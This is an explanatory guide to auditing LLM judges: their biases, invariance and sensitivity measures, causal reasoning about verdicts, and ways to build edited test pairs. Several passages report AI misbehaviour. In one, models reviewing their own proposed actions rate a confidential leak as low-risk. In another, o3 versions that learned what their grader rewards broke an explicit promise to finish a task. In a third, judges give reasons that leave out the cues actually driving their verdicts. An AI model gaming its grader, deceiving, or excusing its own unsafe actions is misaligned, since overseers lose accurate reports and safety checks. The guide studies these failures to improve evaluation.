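# How to tell whether an LLM judge's verdict rests on the evidence

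## LLM judges and what can drive their verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates a piece of work, usually the output of another language model. Its verdict may be a score, a choice between answers, or a pass or fail. Developers use LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive. The verdicts are useful only if they depend on the quality of the work, and an auditor can test whether they do.

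In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with long plain-language answers. Each question came with two answers, and GPT-4o had to pick the better one for correctness and clarity. Two sentences below the answers dated the first to 2025 and the second to 1950. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of the 100 pairs. When the researchers swapped the dates and changed nothing else, it picked the first answer in 42, so at least 30 pairs got opposite verdicts on the same two texts in the same order. The researchers had invented the dates and assigned them without regard to the text, so the dates were not evidence of an answer's age, which can matter because facts go out of date.

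Most audits of a judge have the same parts as that experiment. The criterion is what the judge must assess, here correctness and clarity. It determines which features of the case bear on the correct verdict, and those features are the evidence. A cue is a feature shown to the judge that the auditor has arranged to have no bearing on the correct verdict, such as the date. A test pair is two versions of a case that differ in one chosen respect, and a flip is a change of verdict between them.

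A single flip proves little, because some judges change their verdict even when the prompt is identical. The re-run rate is how often this happens. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent the same prompts twice to judges from 2024 and 2026. On 439 user questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about nine verdicts in 100 and GPT-6.1 Sol about two. If changing a label flipped ten verdicts in 100, that would be good evidence that the label affected Sol but almost none that it affected Haiku. In the experiment with the dates, GPT-4o ran on settings that should make re-runs identical, though the researchers reported no re-run rate. Random variation alone would not favor the newer date so heavily.

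### Forms of judging and where the verdicts go

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms of LLM judging that are still standard. A judge can score a single answer. It can compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie. It can also grade an answer against a reference answer given in the prompt. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring single answers avoids this problem but can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when someone replaces the judge model.

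Giving an LLM judge a reference solution can make it much less likely to accept a wrong answer. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. The reference was GPT-4's own solution, written before it saw the answers. Evidently it could solve many of these problems but was misled by the answers it was judging.

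A newer form, the agentic judge, can use tools to inspect files, run code or query data before giving a verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys of this development, under the name Agent-as-a-Judge. Agentic judges are harder to audit because the evidence is no longer all in the prompt. For example, if an auditor edits a summary of some code, the judge will still get the same results when it runs the code.

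In 2026 several companies also released typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Lukassen and colleagues found that the median 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much per judgment as these models did, so automated judging may soon become far more common.

The form of the judging task limits which cues can affect the verdict. For example, the order of two answers can sway a pairwise choice, but there is no order to consider when the judge sees only one answer.

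LLM judges' verdicts are used to rank models on leaderboards, where a bad verdict can put some models in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4's scores to compare chat models. Verdicts also serve as rewards in training, which *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason to study judges' biases. A third use is controlling what software agents may do. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that review their own proposed changes to a program, and assistants that judge whether their next action is safe to execute, where a bad verdict can let an unsafe action through.

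### The rival drivers of a verdict

Any of the following can produce a verdict, alone or in combination.

- Evidence: one answer states that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, the other states the reverse, and the judge picks the first because it is true.
- Position: GPT-4 preferred an answer by GPT-3.5 when it came first, and preferred the rival answer once Zheng and colleagues swapped the two.
- Labels and style: Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, attributed statements to Chinese individuals, and all the models they tested, DeepSeek Reasoner in particular, agreed with them less.
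- Authorship: Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, and 0 when Khullar and colleagues presented the same leak as the model's own action.
- Earlier verdicts: in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a DeepSeek model's approvals rose by 39 percentage points when the recorded outcomes of three past cases changed from "deny" to "approve".
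- Existing beliefs: Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones, and GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5 seldom did.

An LLM judge that has no reference must rely on its existing beliefs to grade anything. Those beliefs compete with the evidence only when the judge is grading agreement with a supplied reference and the reference contradicts them.

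A judge can also reach a wrong verdict without being swayed by a cue, because it was not shown the material it needed. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October 2026 study of seven public benchmarks, varied only the material shown to three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, and found that the material mattered more than the choice of judge. Or the judge may lack the knowledge or reasoning to see a mistake. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a judgment error and reserve "bias" for systematic shifts caused by task-irrelevant features when the quality of the work is fixed. The two need different remedies, since hiding the labels does not help a judge that cannot spot a false step in a proof.

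### Why agreement with human raters does not settle the matter

The usual way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's. In an early study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with expert raters on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Those figures exclude ties, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie whenever GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 63%. In a separate test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. A judge could therefore agree with experts as often as they agreed with one another and still be strongly influenced by the order of the answers.

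Agreement also depends on how easy the cases are. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in strength between the two competing systems widened. A plainly better answer may well also be longer and more confident, in which case a judge that went by length or confidence would agree with people too. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges, so some of the agreement could come from both being swayed by the same cues.

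An LLM judge, like other machine learning models, can be right for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. Such a classifier does well as long as hospital and disease are correlated. Cases where the evidence supports one verdict and a cue suggests another would expose a judge that relies on the cue.

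*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a test in which four judges checked whether cited documents were still in force, given the publisher's record of replacements. When the record was correct, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some of its links, the judges caught markedly fewer of the outdated citations affected than they had from the texts alone, usually without comment. Testing them only with a correct record would not have revealed this problem. When a label marked the record as unverified or incomplete, three of the four went most of the way back to relying on the texts, which also brought back false alarms.

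A cue can raise a judge's measured accuracy when it happens to push the judge toward the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers that eight typed decision models then judged. The models tended to mark the cited answer down, so the median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

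A cue can predict the right answer without the judge using it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) deals with judges that must name the step at which a task went wrong. If the fault often lies in the last step that contains reasoning, a judge could score well by always naming that step, but a good score does not show that the judge is doing this. The paper proposes a test that moves the cue, leaves the error where it was, and checks whether the judge's answer moves with the cue.

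### From three named biases to the question of why

The systematic study of these judges began in 2023 with the MT-Bench paper by Zheng and colleagues. It named position bias, verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers) and self-enhancement bias (a preference for the judge's own answers). The evidence for self-enhancement bias was inconclusive. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, but judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. At ICLR two years later, Ye and colleagues presented CALM, a framework covering twelve biases. The additions included the influence of a famous model's name, a claimed majority opinion, a fake citation and an emotional tone. For most of the twelve, CALM automatically alters a prompt and measures how often the verdict stays the same, then compares this with re-runs of the unaltered prompt. The six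 judges tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Parts of that catalogue are out of date. Lukassen and colleagues repeated nine of its tests in October 2026 and found that position hardly affected five newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but reactions to tone and citations had not weakened. The effect of length now varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama model preferred longer answers, a Claude model preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, object that earlier studies mostly tracked "what the judge decides, not why". They change a label, keep the texts the same, and check whether the judge's explanation changes along with its ranking. Marioriyad and colleagues had already read the reasons GPT-4o gave in the experiment with the dates, and none of the reasons mentioned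 a date.

### When a model trains on the verdicts

A judge's weaknesses matter more in training because they can pass into the model being trained. If a confident tone earns a higher reward, training will tend to produce a confident tone, whether or not the answers improve. Lukassen and colleagues point out that when the judge's probability serves as the reward, a cue that shifts the probability slightly still changes what the model is rewarded for, even if the verdict stays the same.

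A model may also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and provide it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, and other copies on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

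"Grader" in that study means any automated process that scores a model's output, so the result is not specific to LLM judges. The upward trend also appeared on only some tasks. The result still matters for anyone who audits a judge used in training. The cues the judge responds to may be far more common in the output of a model that has learned to score well with its grader than in the ordinary answers on which an auditor is likely to have tested the judge.

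## What it means for a verdict to rest on the evidence

People, like LLM judges, can be right for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses the relation that holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. A person can have a good reason for a correct belief but hold it on other grounds. The same distinction applies to an LLM judge, whether or not language models have beliefs. The judge has the evidence whenever it is in the prompt, but the auditor wants to know whether the verdict is based on it.

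Most accounts of basing are causal accounts, on which the reason must produce or sustain the belief in the right way. On a dispositional account, which Bondy (2017) describes in *Epistemic basing relation*, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Evans, in *The problem of the basing relation*, starts from the observation that "beliefs stand or fall with their bases". On doxastic accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the person thinks the reason is a good one. That would let an auditor take the judge's word for its reasons. A known counterexample to doxastic accounts is Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his other beliefs do not thereby come to rest on his belief in God.

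An auditor can test the causal and dispositional ideas by editing the prompt. Before doing so, the auditor needs to predict how often the verdict would change if only one feature of the case changed, and decide how often it should.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant when

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X),

where r is the judge's ranking, X the evidence in the texts and C the cue. In words, the distribution of verdicts does not change when the cue changes and the texts stay fixed. The researchers set the cue themselves, which the notation of causal inference writes as do(C). This matters because labels found in the wild may go with better or worse texts.

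The definition concerns a distribution, so it allows for a judge whose verdict varies from run to run. Suppose a judge passes a certain answer nine times in ten, with or without a label. The label has no effect, but a run with it and a run without it will still disagree 18% of the time. That is the judge's re-run rate on that answer, the rate at which two identical runs disagree.

A cue-invariant judge can also be useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly invariant, and they add a second condition: the verdict must change when the evidence changes the correct answer. They measure the two conditions separately. For a judge J, a case x and an edited version Tx:

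- Invariance is Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] over edits that leave the correct verdict as it was.
- Sensitivity is Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] over edits that change the correct verdict.

The size of an edit does not determine whether it changes the correct verdict. Changing "some" to "all" can make a claim false, while the correct verdict can stay the same after a paragraph is rewritten. Someone therefore has to establish the correct verdict before and after each edit. Chen and colleagues had human annotators do this because a language model might miss the same things as the judges.

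A judge that always returns "pass" has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and a judge that flips at any edit has the reverse. Neither evaluates anything, yet an audit that looked only for biases would give the first a perfect mark, and an audit that only planted errors would give the second one. Averaging the two numbers doesn't help, because both judges get 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of the two numbers is possible, so a judge with high invariance can have any sensitivity.

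The auditor also has to check accuracy, because a judge that fails every good answer and passes every bad one scores 1 on both measures. Its verdicts change exactly when they should, but in the wrong direction. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports accuracy next to the flip rate for this reason.

### Comparing judges at matched invariance

Many judges return a score that a cut-off turns into a verdict, so their invariance and sensitivity depend on the cut-off as well as the judge. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10, and its scores shift by half a point when the formatting changes. With a cut-off of 1, nearly everything passes before and after any edit, so invariance is close to 1 and sensitivity is close to 0. If the cut-off moves to where most of the scores lie, more real differences in quality will change the verdict, but so will more of the shifts caused by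 formatting.

Chen and colleagues show that comparing judges at their default cut-offs can make the worse judge look far more responsive to the evidence. To illustrate their example with hypothetical figures, suppose that at the default cut-offs judge A has an invariance of 0.10 and a sensitivity of 0.90, while judge B has an invariance of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.10. Suppose also that moving B's cut-off until its sensitivity is 0.90 would give it an invariance of 0.15, and that B's invariance would also be 0.05 higher than A's at every other level of sensitivity. Then B is the better judge at every level, and A looked better only because of where its cut-off was set.

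Their remedy is to ask every judge for a graded score, apply the cut-offs themselves, and compare the judges' sensitivities at cut-offs where invariance is about equal. This works even for commercial models that return only text. When they required an invariance of at least 0.90 from seven inexpensive judges, average sensitivity was 0.32, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest at 0.56. The matching is only approximate because there are few possible cut-offs for a judge that uses few distinct scores. The seven judges' actual invariances were between 0.91 and 0.98.

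### The criterion decides what counts as evidence

Making a casual sentence formal doesn't change the correct verdict if the judge is checking whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, so this edit tests whether the judge's verdict stays the same. If the judge is grading tone, the same edit may change the correct verdict, and it then tests whether the judge's verdict changes accordingly.

This problem is less obvious with factual questions. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses two rubrics for them. With one, the judge rates how truthful an answer is. With the other, the judge is given a reference answer and rates only how consistent the answer is with it. The two ratings mostly agree as long as the reference is correct and complete.

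An answer can match the reference and still be false, as the false-reference experiment by Lee and colleagues shows. One of their examples changes the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, so a false answer naming Lehmann now matches it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy, measured against the supplied reference, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. If the original references were right, every error with a replaced reference would have been a correct verdict had the judge been asked whether the answer was true. Whether such a verdict fails to follow the evidence or correctly rejects a false reference therefore depends on what the prompt asked for.

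References can also have gaps. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied answers from question-answering systems that had been labelled in a public dataset by comparison with lists of references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect are factually correct. On 26 such answers, LLM judges that saw only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. The low scores don't show that the judges ignored their evidence, because they may have faithfully followed references that were incomplete.

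### When a label is legitimate evidence

An auditor can make a label irrelevant by assigning it at random, but many of the same labels carry information in ordinary use. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then an LLM's, then those of unknown origin. Outside such a test, an expert's answer probably is right more often. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) borrows a distinction from social psychology between informational influence, which is treating other people's opinions as evidence about the world, and normative influence, which is pressure to agree with them.

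Bayes' rule shows how much a reviewer's opinion should change a judge's confidence. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time, on good and bad work alike. A "fail" from this reviewer is then four times as likely for a bad answer as for a good one. If the judge was 90% sure that the answer should pass, its odds were 9 to 1 in favour. After the reviewer's "fail", the odds are 9 to 4, which is a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. The judge should be less confident but still pass the answer, because the reviewer's opinion isn't strong enough evidence to reverse the verdict.

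A judge that started at 60% confidence would be right to reverse its verdict, because the odds that the verdict is correct would fall from 3:2 to 3:8, or about 27%. In general, a reviewer's disagreement should reverse the verdict only if the reviewer's accuracy is higher than the judge's confidence. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's. If the same fluent wording tends to fool both, the reviewer's opinion should count for less.

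If a judge's probability for "pass" falls from 90% to 69%, its verdict is still "pass", so counting flipped verdicts cannot distinguish a proper adjustment from none at all. *BASIL* (2025) describes a finer test, developed for sycophancy. It elicits a model's probabilities before and after new information, then compares the second probability with the one Bayes' rule requires given the model's own prior. The test measures only whether the model updates consistently from its starting point, so a model could do well on it and be badly wrong throughout.

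Random assignment does not entirely solve the problem, because nothing in the judge's prompt indicates that the labels are random. Such a test can show that a label affects the verdict. To show that it affects the verdict too much, the auditor must also state in the prompt how reliable the label is, or that it means nothing.

Some added information should change a judge's verdict even though the correct verdict stays the same, because it lets the judge fix a mistake. For example, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* added short explanations of regional or recent terms to the prompts of judges that apply a safety policy. A judge that had misread a slang term and corrected itself after reading the explanation would score lower on invariance as Chen and colleagues define it. It is therefore fair to require invariance only when the edit gives the judge no information it could properly use.

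### Where the but-for test fails

The simplest causal question is whether the verdict would have differed without the cue. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) calls this the but-for test, which is the standard test in law. A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. These invented pass rates show where the test fails.

| | With approving label | Without label |
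|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Bad evidence | 0.90 | 0.10 |

On good answers the label adds two percentage points, so an auditor who tested it only on those would conclude that it is harmless. On bad answers it adds 80 points and largely decides the verdict. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the label's effect depends on the evidence. The interaction here is 78 points, the difference between 80 and 2. Averaging over all cases can hide it. The label's average effect is 41 points if half the cases are good, but about six if 95% are good, with nearly all the harm in the other 5%.

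The label also makes the verdict depend less on the evidence. Going from bad evidence to good raises the pass rate by 86 points without the label, but by only eight with it. The same judge would therefore appear very good at detecting errors in a sensitivity test on unlabelled answers, and would appear to hardly detect them in the same test on labelled answers.

A good, labelled answer that passed would still have a 96% chance of passing without the label, and a 90% chance with bad evidence in place of the good. The but-for test, applied to each change separately, suggests that neither the label nor the evidence mattered much. Making both changes lowers the chance to 10%. This is overdetermination, where two causes are present and either would be enough, or nearly enough, without the other. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning strikes and an arsonist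 drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. On his definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. If the fire had needed both, each would have passed the but-for test and been a cause in its own right.

Theories of basing differ on whether the pass on the good, labelled answer rests on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares overdetermination to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle that could hold it up alone. On that view, a belief with two sufficient reasons is based on both. The dispositional account seems to imply that the pass does not rest on the evidence, since the judge would usually still pass the answer without it. The dispositional answer is more useful for an audit, because a judge that would have passed the answer anyway offers little protection when the next labelled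 answer is bad.

So a verdict can have a cause without depending on it in the but-for sense. It can also depend on the evidence for the wrong reason. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Sylvia, is rattled, spills hot tea and so believes their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but isn't evidence for it. Similarly, an edit that adds a factual error may also make the sentence clumsy, and a judge may mark it down for the clumsiness. The judge's measured sensitivity would then go up even though it did not detect the error.

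Kevin McCain proposes a repair that counts only direct causes and requires that the reasons be enough to sustain the belief without the other direct causes. Auditors can apply the second requirement by removing the cues and checking that the evidence still produces the right verdict. The invented judge meets this requirement, with pass rates of 0.96 and 0.10 when there is no label, but it is reliable only under that condition.

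### What the judge looks at and how it weighs it

The pass rate of 0.90 for bad, labelled answers has two possible explanations. The judge might detect the fault but give the label more weight, or it might rely on the label without checking the answer.

Philosophers would call it preemption when a cue stops the judge from checking, because one cause prevents another from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who is refused a loan because of her gender before anyone checks her credit. A man with the same bad credit would have had the check and failed it. Gender therefore made no difference under the but-for test, although it was the reason for the refusal.

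Halpern solves this by changing the suspected cause while holding other facts fixed as they actually were. Alice never actually failed a credit check. If that stays fixed and only her gender changes, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause. The method works only if the analysis includes the intermediate step, here the credit check.

An agentic judge's action log can supply that step. An auditor can check whether the judge opens fewer files or runs fewer tests when a change to a program comes with an approving label. The auditor can then run the tests separately and put the results in both versions of the prompt, with and without the label. If the label's effect disappears, the label was probably changing what the judge looked at. Any remaining effect more likely comes from how the judge weighs the evidence. This inference is not certain, because the judge may give more weight to results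 placed in the prompt than to results it has to find itself.

When all the material is in the prompt, there is no log of what the judge attended to. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* suggests that added explanations act on an early step, in which the judge forms a representation of the case. This is plausible for explanations of unfamiliar words, but a flip rate cannot confirm it. The fix depends on which step fails. Requiring an inspection would help a judge that skips the check, but a judge that finds the fault and overrides it needs the label hidden or different instructions for using it.

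### One verdict and the average

Halpern distinguishes type causality, which covers general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, which covers single cases such as "David's smoking caused his cancer". An audit usually produces general claims, and people then want to use them to explain a particular verdict.

Pass rates put bounds on how many passes depended on the label, though they don't identify which ones. The invented judge passes 90 of 100 bad answers that carry the approving label. Without the label it would pass only 10 of the 100, so at least 80 of those 90 passes, or 89%, depended on the label. For good answers, at most four of the 98 passes could have depended on it.

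Repeated runs on a single case can come closer to showing what a particular verdict depended on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out David Lewis's definition for events that involve chance, in which event B depends on event A if B would have been much less likely without A. If a particular bad answer passes in 18 of 20 runs with the label and 2 of 20 without it, the label clearly raises its chance of passing, though any single pass might have happened without the label.

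An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a label turned half of all verdicts from fail to pass and the other half from pass to fail, the overall pass rate would stay at 50% even though every verdict had flipped. The auditor therefore needs the share of verdicts that flipped as well as the change in the pass rate. Both figures apply only to the cases and edits used in the test. Chen and colleagues say that invariance and sensitivity figures can't be interpreted unless the report names the edits used.

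### Stating the claim

A causal claim needs a comparison. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and has an allergic reaction. The theft caused the reaction compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with buying the same cake. Likewise, the effect of an approving label may depend on whether the auditor compares it with no label, a neutral label or a disapproving one, so the claim has to state both the label and what it was compared with.

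*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) asks for similar care with a judge's scores, including a statement of which cases the judge saw, how much its verdicts moved under perturbation and what protocol the evaluators followed. A well-formed claim about what drives a verdict could follow this template:

> Changing [cue or evidence] from [version A] to [version B], while holding [everything else relevant] fixed, changed the verdicts of [judge model, settings and prompt] under [criterion] on [range of cases] by [size of effect, with its uncertainty and the re-run rate].

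For the invented judge, the main finding might read: "We asked model M, using prompt P, whether answers to 400 pharmacy questions were factually correct. It passed 90% of the wrong answers when the line 'approved by a reviewer' appeared below them, and 10% of the same answers without that line. It passed 98% of the correct answers with the line and 96% without it. When we ran identical prompts again, 2% of the verdicts changed."

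## Making test pairs that differ in one respect

An auditor measures invariance with neutral edits, which should not change the correct verdict, and sensitivity with evidence edits, which should. A good judge can look biased if a supposedly neutral edit changes what the text claims, or unresponsive if an evidence edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged.

### Edits that rules can make

The safest neutral edits leave the judged text unchanged. A short script can swap two answers or change the label beside them, then confirm that the answers are still the same, character for character. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) covers seven biases. For four of them, including claims of prestige and of majority support, a fixed template adds the cue without changing the answer. For the other three (citations, length and emotional tone), a language model rewrites the answer. A human evaluation in the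 paper found no measurable change in perceived quality after these rewrites, but that is weaker evidence than an exact match, because a difference too small for human raters to detect can still shift an LLM judge's score.

Rules can also alter the text itself. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) introduces spelling and punctuation errors with rules that never add, remove or reorder content words. It assumes that the correct labels still apply and does not check each item. This is reasonable for most typos, although a misplaced comma can change the meaning. *DynaCF* (2026) makes simple substitutions and, for maths and code, discards any edited version that does not preserve key elements such as numbers. Anyone can repeat rule-based edits exactly, but someone must be able to describe the change in advance, which is hard for something like "more formal".

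### Paraphrases and matched controls

Paraphrasing usually takes a language model, and a person or program then has to check the result. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool for rewording text without changing its meaning. When Llama-3.3-70B compared 313 of the tool's text pairs, it classified all of the formatting changes and 74% of the word-level changes as keeping the meaning. The paper also reports how much of the text changed, since a checker could rate two texts as equivalent only because they are nearly identical.

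Even an accurate edit changes more than one thing. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them when the edit changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when it paraphrased a single sentence, so the first figure alone does not show a gender effect. Changing the gender also changes the wording, and the model may react to any new wording. DeepSeek-R1 was answering questions, but an LLM judge could react to rewording in the same way.

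Yang and colleagues build a control for each targeted edit. A language model paraphrases the original, changing about the same fraction of the text as the targeted edit did. It gets up to 50 attempts to match that fraction to within half a percentage point. The auditor can then test whether the cue affects the verdict more than a similar amount of ordinary rewording does. The auditor can't learn this from the re-run rate, because re-running a prompt changes no words.

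### Edits that change the evidence

One way to change the evidence is to edit the source an answer relies on and keep the answer the same. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a language model picks one value that decides the answer, such as a location, and rewrites every passage that states or implies it. If one passage kept the old value, the sources would contradict each other and there would be no clear correct verdict. A validation step removes rewrites that fail, including 3 of the 12 location changes.

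Another way is to put an error into good work. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, started from 450 solutions to maths problems in which human annotators had marked every step correct. A language model replaced one step in each with a plausible step that did not follow, so the position of the error was known. As evidence that the errors were real, Mittal and Arike cite the instructions to the editing model, an analysis of the types of edit, and the fact that all three of their judges caught 79.8% of the errors. The judges' results don't show whether the remaining fifth are subtle errors or harmless rewrites, and those are the cases that would separate a good judge from a mediocre one.

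Many audits have one model check another's edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a software library from RAND, used Gemini 3 Pro for this and made human review optional. Human reviewers accepted every edit for three benchmarks of essays and single responses. But they had to correct 14 of the 16 records of software agents at work that a model had edited to break a rule, largely because the editing model's safety training interfered.

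*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) measures how good such checkers are. It uses 529 edits of restaurant reviews, which crowd workers had made to change the opinion of the food or the service and other workers had then labelled. An edit passed only if two language models both approved it. This check rejected 84% of the edits that had failed according to the human labels, and raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. But it also rejected half of the good edits, some for poor fluency or for changes the labels did not cover. This would matter little if the loss were random, but if the checkers tend to reject changes that language models have trouble detecting, the test becomes too easy for the judges.

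### A protocol in which people decide

Chen and colleagues ran into exactly that problem. They wanted to know whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some of their evidence edits widen what the claim covers, for example by changing "some" to "all". They call these scope edits. Strength edits make the claim more certain, for example by changing "may reduce noise" to "reduces noise". In an early version of the procedure, a language model had to agree that each edit made the claim broader. It rejected 12 of 12 strength edits, each time acknowledging the change and denying that it mattered. The final protocol gives that decision to people:

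1. A model from one family edits a sentence. Its instructions allow one change of a named type, forbid any change to numbers, entities or findings, and keep the length within 10%.
2. A model from a second family verifies that the facts are the same, that the requested change is the one that occurred, that the tone is comparable, and that neither sentence mentions its source with words like "this study".
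3. Three people independently read both sentences in random order, next to the evidence. They say which sentence, if either, claims more than the evidence supports, and quote the words that go too far. They also say whether both sentences state the same facts.
4. Models from a third family act as the judges.

The annotators did not know which sentence had been edited or what type of edit it was. Neutral and evidence edits were mixed together so that annotators could not guess the expected answer from the type of edit. About 24% of the candidate pairs never reached the annotators, mostly because the length had changed too much.

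Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if it met two conditions. Annotators had to agree with one another on at least 75% of the edits of that type, a threshold set before any data came in, and the majority answer for the individual edit had to match its intended effect. They kept 246 of the 288 evidence edits and 96 of the 190 neutral edits.

| Edit | Intended as | Agreement | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
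| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Evidence (scope) | 0.97 | 25 of 25 |
| Widen the population | Evidence (scope) | 0.86 | 34 of 42 |
| Strengthen a quantifier | Evidence (scope) | 0.96 | 31 of 32 |
| Restate one observation as a general property | Evidence (scope) | 0.85 | 26 of 45 |
| Remove a condition | Evidence (strength) | 0.87 | 33 of 35 |
| Remove a hedge | Evidence (strength) | 0.85 | 48 of 58 |
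| Add an intensifier | Evidence (strength) | 0.95 | 49 of 51 |
| Change the formatting | Neutral | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |
| Make the wording more formal | Neutral | 0.98 | 54 of 55 |
| Reorder clauses | Neutral | 0.97 | 22 of 23 |
| Pad the sentence | Neutral | 0.69 | 0 of 59 |
| Add a clause that renames something | Neutral | 0.40 | 0 of 33 |

High agreement among annotators does not mean that an edit worked. When the editing model restated a single observation as a general property, the annotators agreed with each other as often as usual, but they often agreed that the claim had not changed. An auditor who trusted all 45 of those edits would have marked judges down for keeping verdicts that were still correct.

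The threshold uses plain agreement because Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is misleadingly low when nearly every answer is the same. Annotators agreed 97.6% of the time on changes of formality, yet kappa was only 0.324. A threshold based on kappa would have removed one of the cleanest types of edit in the study.

### When padding changes the claim

Nearly all the lost neutral edits were of the two types that make a sentence longer. The editing model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known" and "in practice", which add claims that were not in the evidence, even though they read like filler. In 31 of the first 46 lengthened pairs (67.4%), most of the annotators found that one sentence claimed more than the evidence supported.

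Three revisions of the editing instructions failed to stop this. A program worked better: it checked each pair against a fixed list of such phrases and discarded any matching pair before it reached the verifying model. With this filter, the same annotators found the problem in 5 of 46 new pairs (10.9%).

Agreement still did not improve. One annotator judged that the claim had changed in 32 of the 46 new pairs, while the other two almost never thought so. They disagreed about edits that describe a thing more precisely, such as adding "the artificially designed particles" after "aerosols". The instructions did not cover whether such edits change a claim. The annotator who saw changes was probably not careless, having agreed with the others on 88% of the main batch. Both types of lengthening stayed below the required level of agreement, so Chen and colleagues dropped them. Their invariance figures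 therefore don't measure sensitivity to length.

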